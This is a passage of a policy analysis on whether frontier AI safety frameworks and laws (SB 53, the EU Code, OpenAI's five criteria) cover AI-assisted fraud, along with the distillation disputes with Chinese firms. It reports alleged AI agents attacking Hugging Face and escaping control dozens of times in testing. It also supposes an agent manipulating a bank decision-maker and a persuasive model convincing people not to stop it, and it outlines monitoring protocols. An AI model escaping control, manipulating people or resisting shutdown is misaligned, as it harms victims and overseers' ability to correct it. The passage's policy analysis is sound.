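The Code could also cover the ring as a threat to economic security, if a company identified it when searching for other risks. Total losses matter more under the Code than under SB 53, because the Code has no single-incident condition. The main obstacle is that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If an older model could write the ring's messages just as well, a company could reasonably say that the risk did not come from frontier capabilities.

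The experts who led the drafting read the law narrowly. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. On this reading, companies should consider large-scale scams but could well conclude that such scams are not a systemic risk.

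The agent fits the Code more easily, because the person it manipulates can transfer $1.5 billion and is probably a "high-stakes decision-maker". The theft might count as cyber offence if the agent broke into the bank's systems instead, or as loss of control if its user could not stop it. Unlike SB 53, the Code can cover the theft even if a criminal supervises the agent throughout.

The rules for reporting incidents are broader too. Signatories must report serious harm to property within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, with no billion-dollar minimum. They may report several similar incidents together. The theft of someone's life savings could arguably qualify if the company learned of its model's role, although companies must interpret the Code in light of its focus on systemic risk.

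### SB 53 in practice

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a study of how California should carry out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats the law mainly as a way of gathering evidence. Companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The study calls SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be the last.

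They find that important choices remain open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how the state should sort through incident reports. California also needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their other priority is preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. Their summary does not list fraud as a priority.

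The concern about incident reports seems justified. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators full details. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

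The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53's penalty clause. One possible reason is that SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. An attack that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion generally counts as one only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

### Do these laws require traceability?

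None of these laws expressly requires that every misuse be traceable to a provider and a customer account. Under SB 53, an incident report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It does not have to identify the customer. The RAISE Act requires the same information in its incident reports, although New York's new office can write further regulations.

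The EU Code comes closer. After a serious incident, a company must document the chain of events, the model involved and, to the best of its knowledge, the inputs and outputs that contributed. It must keep this information for at least five years. Because companies can lose such information before they learn of an incident, the Code also requires them to have ways of recording it beforehand.

But the Code largely lets the company choose its methods. It lists privacy-preserving logs, watermarks and other ways of showing where content came from only as examples of monitoring methods, and limiting access to vetted users only as an example of a safeguard. A company could follow the Code without being able to link a scam message to the account that produced it.

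Another part of the AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The marks are meant to make such content easier to detect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They could help a bank or an investigator recognize a fake video, but knowing that AI made it is not enough to identify the provider or the customer.

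The agents in the Hugging Face case were OpenAI's and ran in its research environment. But according to California's complaint, OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later.

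## The case for covering only catastrophic harm

Companies that leave fraud out of their frameworks argue that testing a model before release, and halting work if the results are bad, are special measures that developers should reserve for harms too large or too sudden to deal with in other ways. Anthropic took this view in its first policy in 2023, which described AI risks as a spectrum and aimed its commitments at "the more extreme end". OpenAI later turned the idea into an explicit test.

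### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, which under its definition means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards, if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

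1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale defined above.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
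5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or no feasible measure could prevent the harm from following.

A capability that fails the test can still become a Research Category, which OpenAI studies further. Nuclear weapons are in this group even though OpenAI thinks they could be extremely destructive. One reason is that OpenAI cannot fully study their development outside a classified setting.

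The Frontier Model Forum looks for four similar features, but measurability is not one of them. The Forum also accepts that a credible risk may be very unlikely, as long as developers don't become "overly speculative".

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

### The argument for a short list

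The argument begins with the burden a framework can place on a developer. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework also required it to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

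Eleven days later, OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring an activity added roughly 20% to the computing power that activity used. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, three teams receive an alert. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

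No company could do all this for every crime a chatbot might assist. But OpenAI spent most of this effort containing models that could break into computer systems, and it was also responding to the Hugging Face attack. Testing how well a model can run a scam would presumably cost much less. The expense is therefore a better argument against halting development over fraud than against testing for it.

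The Frontier Model Forum points out that people working in nuclear energy, finance and national security all separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. Extreme risks often come without adequate warning, so developers may not have time to react. For example, once someone has released a dangerous pathogen, it is too late to prevent the release by making the model refuse to help.

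Scams are different because early cases can help prevent later ones. When the first victims complain, the provider can close the scammer's account and banks can warn their customers. OpenAI similarly says that past use of its models is an important source of information about existing risks, but that a new risk may require strong safeguards before it has harmed anyone.

Companies also worry about spreading their attention too thin. Anthropic says it deals with some legal requirements in separate documents to keep its policy focused "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". That reason would apply to fraud too. The Forum similarly says that companies can allocate resources in proportion to the likelihood and impact of each risk.

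None of them offers evidence that a longer list would weaken work on weapons. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in 2025 and kept its weapons threshold. Still, the concern is reasonable, because each new Tracked Category at OpenAI would take some of the time of the single Safety Advisory Group that reviews threat models, test results and safeguards for every category.

Finally, companies say they have other ways to deal with lesser harms. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic pointed to its usage policy, which bans fraud. Fraud is also a crime, which police, courts and banks dealt with long before chatbots existed. On this view, adding fraud to a framework would create a burdensome safeguard where society already has several less burdensome ones.

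Another of the Forum's reasons is that countries generally agree about the risks that frameworks cover, whereas culture may affect how people see other AI risks. This could justify leaving out some kinds of political persuasion, but it is a weaker reason to leave out fraud, which is illegal almost everywhere.

### Fraud against the five criteria

AI-assisted fraud probably meets the first criterion. Scammers have to spend time on each victim, sometimes weeks, which limits how many people a fraud ring can deceive. A model that could hold thousands of convincing conversations at once would largely remove that limit. If many rings used such models, the losses could plausibly become enormous. Each step is fairly ordinary, so this scenario is easier to believe than some already in frameworks.

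It is debatable whether fraud can be measured. A company can test how persuasive a model is, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did, but a fraud ring's income also depends on finding victims and moving money without being caught. OpenAI faces a similar problem with biological weapons, and it tests models on five stages of making one, from the initial idea to release. A company could likewise divide a scam into stages and test models on each. Nobody would know at first how closely the scores tracked real losses, but the same is true of the weapons tests.

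Severity is much harder to establish. At $2,000 a victim, a fraud ring would need 100 million victims to cause $200 billion in losses, and no single ring could come close to that. Fraud could meet this criterion only if OpenAI added up the losses from many rings and then worked out how much of the total came from AI.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not rule this out, because it doesn't require the damage to come from one event or to occur within a set period. OpenAI also considers cyberattacks in aggregate, since one danger it associates with the High threshold is a large increase in the volume of existing attacks.

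The industry has not settled how to count many small contributions to harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes this as an open question for cyberattacks, where a model might help one attacker carry out an enormous attack or help many novices enough that together they overwhelm defenders. The same question arises with fraud, which doesn't require hacking.

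Fraud could meet the fourth criterion even though it is an old crime, because the criterion is broader than the phrase "net new" suggests. An old crime can qualify if AI allows a new kind of criminal to commit it, or makes it possible on a new scale or at a new cost. For example, three people who could use AI to do the work of a large call centre, in languages none of them speaks, would arguably qualify. The 2021 baseline also makes it easier for fraud to qualify, since it predates ChatGPT. Whether AI has changed fraud this much is a question of evidence.

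Fraud does worst on the fifth criterion. A victim may feel the loss at once and never get the money back, but the total loss builds up over months or years.

The third and fifth criteria together exclude fraud. One person's loss may be permanent, but it is far too small to count as severe. The losses of millions of people might be large enough, but they would not happen all at once, and there would usually be time to prevent some of them. A possible exception is a single deception that sets off a run on several large banks, which might meet both criteria, but most scams are very different from this.

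### Did OpenAI design the test to exclude persuasion?

OpenAI introduced the five criteria in April 2025, in the same revision that removed persuasion from the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised the revision's clearer risk categories, while others voiced concerns about the revision.

In the blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly objected to OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework. The only technical reason he could find for the removal was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He quoted an assessment from OpenAI's own model o3 that this requirement "looks engineered rather than principled".

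Mowshowitz considered that verdict partly unfair. He agreed that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out. His main objection was that persuasion might not be such a harm, because an extremely persuasive model might convince people not to stop it.

This is a good argument for tracking extreme persuasion, but a weaker one for tracking ordinary fraud, because victims usually find out eventually that they were deceived. Even if a victim refuses to believe that she has been talking to a scammer, the scammer has not convinced her bank or her family.

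Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI did not invent the requirement as a way to drop persuasion. OpenAI says its criteria drew partly on Meta's framework, and Mowshowitz traces the requirement to Meta. Yet Meta's framework covered large-scale fraud and scams, which suggests that what a similar test excludes depends heavily on how a company applies it.

OpenAI refers to its definition of severe harm and says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it doesn't specify which criteria they fail, so severity may have mattered as much as irreversibility.

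The same revision made nuclear weapons a Research Category, and it is harder to see why it did not do the same for persuasion. OpenAI says it continues to study persuasion elsewhere. It also supports state laws on identifying the origin of AI-generated content, as part of the society-wide response it favours. Mowshowitz accepted that society has a role, but doubted that any such response could cope with a model able to convince almost anyone.

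OpenAI's framework still covers a small part of persuasion. One of its Research Categories, Long-range Autonomy, covers models that can carry out a long and dangerous operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The description includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which trick people into giving access or information. The framework therefore covers a model's ability to deceive people when the model uses it to complete a cyberattack, but not when a scammer uses it to steal someone's savings.

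### Losses that victims never recover

Another objection is that the companies are wrong to treat fraud as reversible. Victims often never get their money back, especially if it has gone abroad, and closing the scammer's account doesn't recover it. An elderly person who loses her retirement savings may not have time to earn them again.

Defenders of a narrow scope can reply that the criterion applies to the severe harm as a whole. A bank or government can compensate a fraud victim, even if it often doesn't, but nobody can compensate people who have died. Stopping a fraud ring also protects the people it would have deceived next.

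A pathogen keeps spreading after the police arrest the person who released it, while a scam generally stops when the scammers do, although another ring may soon take their place. This difference matters even if, as a critic might answer, a pandemic also develops over months and leaves time to save many lives.

This reply is reasonable, but the case for leaving fraud out then depends on other safeguards actually stopping the rings. If providers cannot find the accounts responsible, or if scammers use open-weight models, the harm is less reversible in practice than in theory.

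### Risks that nobody has thought of

Mowshowitz also criticized OpenAI for covering only dangers that it can name and measure. According to OpenAI, the 2023 version of its framework included a process for identifying unknown risks. The 2025 version dropped unknown risks as a category. In Mowshowitz's view, OpenAI now revises the framework only after an unknown risk becomes known, which defeats the purpose of preparing for it.

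OpenAI says that it reviews its Tracked Categories periodically and when it learns significant new information. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers look for emerging risks by investigating how people use their models after release and by consulting experts from other fields. Developers can then use the Forum's four features to decide whether a new risk belongs in their framework.

Monitoring of this kind could work quite well against a new type of scam, which would harm some people before it harmed many. The reply is weakest for sudden catastrophes, which frameworks exist to prevent, because monitoring might not reveal the threat until the first incident had already done the damage.

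### What each document requires of the company

The case for a narrow scope relies on usage policies to deal with fraud. Those policies mainly govern customers, and a ban on fraud does not require the provider to test for it.

A framework commits the company to considerably more. For its tracked capabilities, OpenAI promises to test every covered model before release, using the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request for safety reasons. This is meant to show what a determined attacker could get from the model.

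The results go to the Safety Advisory Group. If the model has reached a High threshold, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for releasing the model, although it may redact some details.

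Anthropic promises to explain in its regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy. Employees can report possible violations anonymously.

These commitments are weaker than they may sound:

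- OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.
- If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.
- Anthropic describes the safety goals in its public roadmap as "not hard commitments", though it promises to report whether it meets them.

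One critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

OpenAI's handling of Astra supports both sides. The framework led OpenAI to pause work and strengthen its security before releasing the model, steps that no usage policy would have required. But in April 2025, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached one, apparently without having updated the framework.

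California can penalize a large developer that fails to follow the framework SB 53 requires. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but it designates a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under SB 53. Anthropic likewise keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If either company added fraud only to its main safety framework, it would be publicly promising to test for it, but California probably couldn't enforce that promise under SB 53.

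## The case for putting rival states first

Companies that cover only catastrophic harm rank threats by the damage they could do. Other people worry most about which country has the best models. They think the gravest danger is that a rival state, usually China, will steal, copy or overtake leading American models. This view has had limited influence on the companies' capability thresholds, but it shaped much of American AI policy in 2026.

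### Amodei's argument about China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Two developments had convinced him: AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Neither development involved China. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

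Concern about China limits how far Amodei is willing to slow AI development. He believes that if careful companies stop building AI, they leave it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

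The export controls help make the slowdown possible. If American companies have a year's lead, they can spend several months on safety work without losing it. That lead shrinks if Chinese companies can quickly copy each new model. Amodei therefore shares the concern about rival states, but he doesn't clearly rank it above the danger of losing control of AI.

### Why copying worries Washington

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats China as more central to the problem. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that China has plenty of talent, energy and data, but that export controls have left it short of computing power. Chinese developers try to close the gap by smuggling chips, making their own and renting foreign hardware. They also benefit from industrial espionage and distillation.

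Distillation gets around the defences that companies have built to protect their model weights, because the copier needs only the model's answers. CNAS describes four uses for those answers:

- The copier can ask the stronger model to write new training examples.
- It can collect the model's step-by-step reasoning and train its own model to imitate it.
- It can have the model remove errors and duplicates from existing training data.
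- It can use the model to grade its own model's work during reinforcement learning.

Once one Chinese company has made these gains, others can copy from it. CNAS thinks the results will reach the Chinese military and security services. It says a People's Liberation Army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that uses DeepSeek's model. It also expects better models to help Chinese hacking groups such as Volt Typhoon, which has broken into critical American infrastructure.

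### What Anthropic said about three Chinese companies

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using Claude to improve their own models, in violation of its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
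|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, and answers to political questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, who ran large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers.

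A single request may look innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which an honest business might well send. The copying becomes visible when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic says it identified the companies through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

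Anthropic argued that copied models would probably lack the safeguards that stop both "state and non-state actors" from using AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also used the findings to defend export controls, saying that copying on this scale takes advanced chips and that people wrongly treat rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed.

Some Chinese academics saw the accusations as a pretext. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai called the American response "a new round of technology controls" in the name of distillation, and attributed it to unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. This claim about motives could be right even if all of Anthropic's figures are accurate. Wang Xiang, another researcher at Fudan, has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS takes as a hint that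 they depend on distillation.

### NSTM-4 and the accusations that followed

The White House sided with Anthropic. On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memorandum called NSTM-4. It accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", as Asia Times reported.

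According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), NSTM-4 acknowledges that the copies do not fully match the originals but says they can perform about as well on selected benchmarks and cost less. It also warns that copying can remove a model's security measures and the mechanisms meant to keep it truthful and ideologically neutral.

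The memorandum committed the government to telling AI companies what it knew about the copiers and their tactics, helping the companies coordinate their defences, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It imposed no penalties.

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that he did not explain how the government knew. Johnson also describes a larger campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, in which 25,000 fraudulent accounts were used for 28.8 million interactions in six weeks.

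In November, a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which reported the findings, also noted that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere.

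### The bill on model theft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would let the government punish foreign copiers of American AI models. As introduced on 15 April, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The definition applies only if the copier gets around access controls, uses false or unauthorized credentials, or breaks terms that specifically forbid such copying. Officials could infer the copier's purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of requests.

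Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to identify the copiers and the resellers that help them. It would publish a list of the copiers. A government committee would then decide whether to put copiers or resellers on the Entity List, which restricts foreign organisations' access to American technology. The president could also block their property and transactions in the United States.

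The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, with an amendment that put the Commerce Department, instead of the State Department, in charge of the assessment. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated in May that the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* suggested that Congress might add the bill to the annual defence bill.

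It apparently had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) still urged the federal government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. As of October, the government also had not used its existing power to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A separate bipartisan bill that month would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance on distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

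### Would these measures hinder a fraudster?

Most measures against rival states would do little to stop a scam ring that uses a hosted chatbot.

| Measure | How it works against a rival state | Effect on a fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Makes it harder to steal a model outright | Very little, unless thieves would otherwise publish the weights |
| Export controls | Limit the computing power available for training and large-scale copying | Very little: a scam ring does not need a data centre, though better open-weight models may arrive later |
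| Sanctions | Raise the cost of copying and of helping copiers | Some, if the ring buys access from a sanctioned reseller |
| Sharing of intelligence | Helps companies recognise the same copier on several platforms | Potentially useful, if companies also share information about fraud |
| Government testing | Shows which models have abilities that matter for national security | Little for scams, but tests of hacking ability could help against extortionists |

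The government is trying to strengthen the first of these defences. In June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, directing senior officials to help companies prevent the theft and copying of advanced models and to help secure data centres, according to GovExec (2026).

On export controls, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, criticised NSTM-4 for not addressing advanced chips or Chinese companies' use of them abroad. IAPS's follow-up memo on distillation recommended action on both. A Commerce Department rule has since restricted Chinese access to large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres. It took effect on 19 November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

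Measures against resellers overlap most with fraud prevention. If a scam ring and a Chinese AI company use the same network of accounts, closing the network cuts off both, at least until they find another. But the House bill covers resellers only in certain cases. On a plain reading, a reseller in China that helps scammers there get around a provider's location restrictions could qualify, even if the scammers never train a model. A reseller that serves scammers in a country the bill does not cover generally would not qualify, even if the scams were identical.

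The search for copiers may also miss fraudsters. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive requests aimed at a narrow set of skills, but a scam ring might send far fewer requests and vary them for each victim. Other clues, such as one payment method shared by many accounts, would help catch both. Anthropic has also strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, and those checks could stop a fraudster posing as one of these customers.

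The Frontier Model Forum gives companies a place to share such clues, but uncertainty about competition law has limited what they exchange about distillation, according to a Just Security article. The article recommends official guidance, followed later by a legal exemption for specified AI security risks. An exemption limited to distillation would still leave companies unsure whether they could share information about a fraud ring.

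The White House's testing framework is voluntary. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a way for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. According to Amodei, the later White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged companies to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded outside evaluators. Such evaluators could test how well a model runs a scam, but they have little reason to do so in a national security assessment.

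### How much does the evidence show?

The argument that a Chinese lead would be dangerous assumes that copying could help China catch up and that the world would be much less safe if it did. Critics can fairly say that advocates have not fully established either claim.

CNAS bases its argument partly on the scale of the copying. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. CNAS says even a third of that would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for one stage of training its R1 model.

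But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the three companies' exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it obtained roughly 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 figure. The comparison is much stronger for MiniMax, which accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges.

The volume of text also doesn't show how much a model improved. CNAS acknowledges that a direct test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the copied data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do relatively well on technical benchmarks, which could result from copying or from a decision to focus on commercially useful skills. IAPS's original March memo, *AI Distillation Attacks*, notes that training on another model's answers does not always help.

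CNAS's main reply is that successful companies would be foolish to spend so much effort on copying if it didn't work. In November, The Business Times published stronger evidence in a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Z.AI, the Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but fell behind schedule, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. This suggests that at least one company relied on copying to some extent. Z.AI still released another model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let it match much larger models.

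Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the frontier vary. DeepSeek has said that its V4 model is about three to six months behind, according to Lawfare. The British government puts the lag for leading Chinese open-weight models at about eight months, according to IAPS. The military uses that CNAS describes involve models behind the frontier, so keeping the US lead will not prevent all the damage a rival state could do.

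Supporters of early action say that governments can't wait for proof, because once a rival has overtaken the United States, it is too late to act. CNAS says the existing evidence is enough to act on, and IAPS recommends precaution whether or not distillation works well today. That position is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it should also be willing to act on incomplete evidence about AI-assisted fraud, at least where the measures impose little burden.

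### Can concern about rivals make AI less safe?

A government that fears losing a race has an incentive to take risks. NSPM-11, for example, orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and bars companies from disabling, degrading or modifying systems that American forces depend on without the government's approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. A company that discovered a dangerous flaw in such a system might need permission to fix it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for hearings on whether the rush leaves Americans exposed.

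Many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning so that rivals cannot train on it. This defence against copying presumably also makes it harder for independent researchers to see why a model misbehaved.

Amodei responds that a lead can provide time for safety work. He wants to combine export controls with laws that require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and that limit how quickly AI can improve itself. These policies are compatible, but Amodei concedes that staying ahead "also accelerates the field", and a company that is always afraid of losing its lead may never use that time for safety.

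Protecting model weights conflicts less with safety than rushing models into military use does. A thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards, so good security helps protect the public as well as the developer's lead.

### The cost to lawful users

The House bill could also affect people with no ties to Chinese intelligence. Part of its definition of an attack depends on a provider's terms of service, a private contract that the provider can change. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports concerns that the bill sets too low a standard of evidence for the public list of attackers and lacks explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

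Just Security warns that sanctions would require cloud companies to screen customers more carefully, and that American firms with products built on Chinese open-weight models could face difficult legal questions. More monitoring could also conflict with privacy promises. Amazon, for instance, promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts or the answers they receive with the developers of the models it hosts.

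Critics also point out that American AI companies trained their models on other people's work, often without permission or payment. This makes it harder for those companies to present the dispute as simple theft, though it doesn't excuse the use of fake accounts.

Supporters can point out that the bill does not treat training that complies with a provider's terms as an attack, and does not class services as illicit resellers merely because they hide users' locations to protect free expression. Congress could narrow the definition of an attack to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, and require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, as some critics propose. Just Security recommends licences and transition periods to reduce the disruption from sanctions. Because the bill makes sanctions optional, the president could also withhold them if a company stopped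 copying.

### Does this view leave out ordinary crime on purpose?

The House bill leaves out ordinary crime by design. A scam ring that uses Claude to defraud Americans has not committed a model extraction attack, because it does not build another model. NSTM-4's four commitments also concern distillation. Neither omission shows that policymakers consider fraud unimportant, since a bill on model theft would not normally cover romance scams.

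For Anthropic and Amodei, the omission looks more like a matter of emphasis. Amodei includes cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI, and neither requires a state. Anthropic's warning about copied models without safeguards also applies to criminals, because if a Chinese company releases such a model openly, a fraudster can download it and Anthropic cannot trace its use. But Anthropic's examples of misuse by non-state actors are biological weapons and cyberattacks, not fraud.

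The main argument for putting rival states first gives little reason to act against fraud, though people who accept it could support such action without changing their minds about China. The argument would justify closing a reseller that serves both a Chinese laboratory and a scam ring, but not searching for the ring after it opened its own account.

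## The case for covering fraud and other ordinary crime

An AI company that focuses on catastrophe or on China has little reason to test how well its model can run a scam. The main reason to test anyway is that scams are so common. Each one does little harm compared with a pandemic, but Americans reported losing more than $15 billion to fraud in 2025. A framework that judges one incident at a time ignores nearly all of that loss.

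### An auditing proposal that includes fraud

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed in January that independent auditors examine leading AI companies, much as accountants examine a company's books. The auditors would see confidential information. They would check a company's claims about safety and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. Audits would cover four kinds of risk:

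- intentional misuse of AI systems
- unintended behavior, such as an AI system permanently deleting critical files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model's weights or customers' data
- harm that grows out of people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence

The proposal lists fraud under misuse, alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, large-scale disinformation, violent crime and child sexual abuse material. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars for misuse, but it limits audits to harms directly linked to something the company did or failed to do. It leaves out broader social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. A scam run through a hosted chatbot fits this scope fairly well, because the provider could have refused the requests or closed the account. The proposal covers only models whose weights stay private, so it offers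 little help with scammers who download a model.

Brundage and colleagues compared their four categories with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every incident except those that did little damage or involved no frontier system, such as accidents with self-driving cars. The scope therefore matches the harms people report, though the database probably misses most scams.

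They also judged that company policies and the laws of California and New York cover misuse only partly, while the EU Code covers it fully. The Code's rating is generous for fraud, because a company can follow the Code and still conclude that fraud is not a systemic risk.

Auditors also need a standard to apply. If a company's framework has no threshold for fraud, an auditor can check whether the company closes scammers' accounts in line with its usage policy, but not whether its model has become too useful to scammers. Including fraud in an audit's scope therefore achieves much less unless the company's framework covers it too.

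### Describing the scammer before the test

Brundage and colleagues found that companies and outside evaluators rarely publish detailed threat models. Zhang offers a taxonomy for writing them, which describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. It covers only CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, so the last column of this table extends it to fraud with an illustrative example, a romance scam ring.

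| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Romance scam ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in existing products | Makes breakthroughs in AI | Lowest tier |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field | Skilled: can run a scam and solve problems unaided |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a few people who do everything | An institution with 100 or more members | 12 to 30 people with defined roles |
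| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | Lowest tier |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $1,000 to $50,000 |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more | One to six months |

A profile like this affects what a company should test. The ring already knows how to deceive people, so it would gain little from a model that can explain how romance scams work and much more from one that lets each member talk to many more victims at once. The test should also last for weeks, because the scam depends on building trust slowly, which a one-hour session would miss. A profile of a beginner would require a different test, because a beginner might need the model to explain how the scam works.

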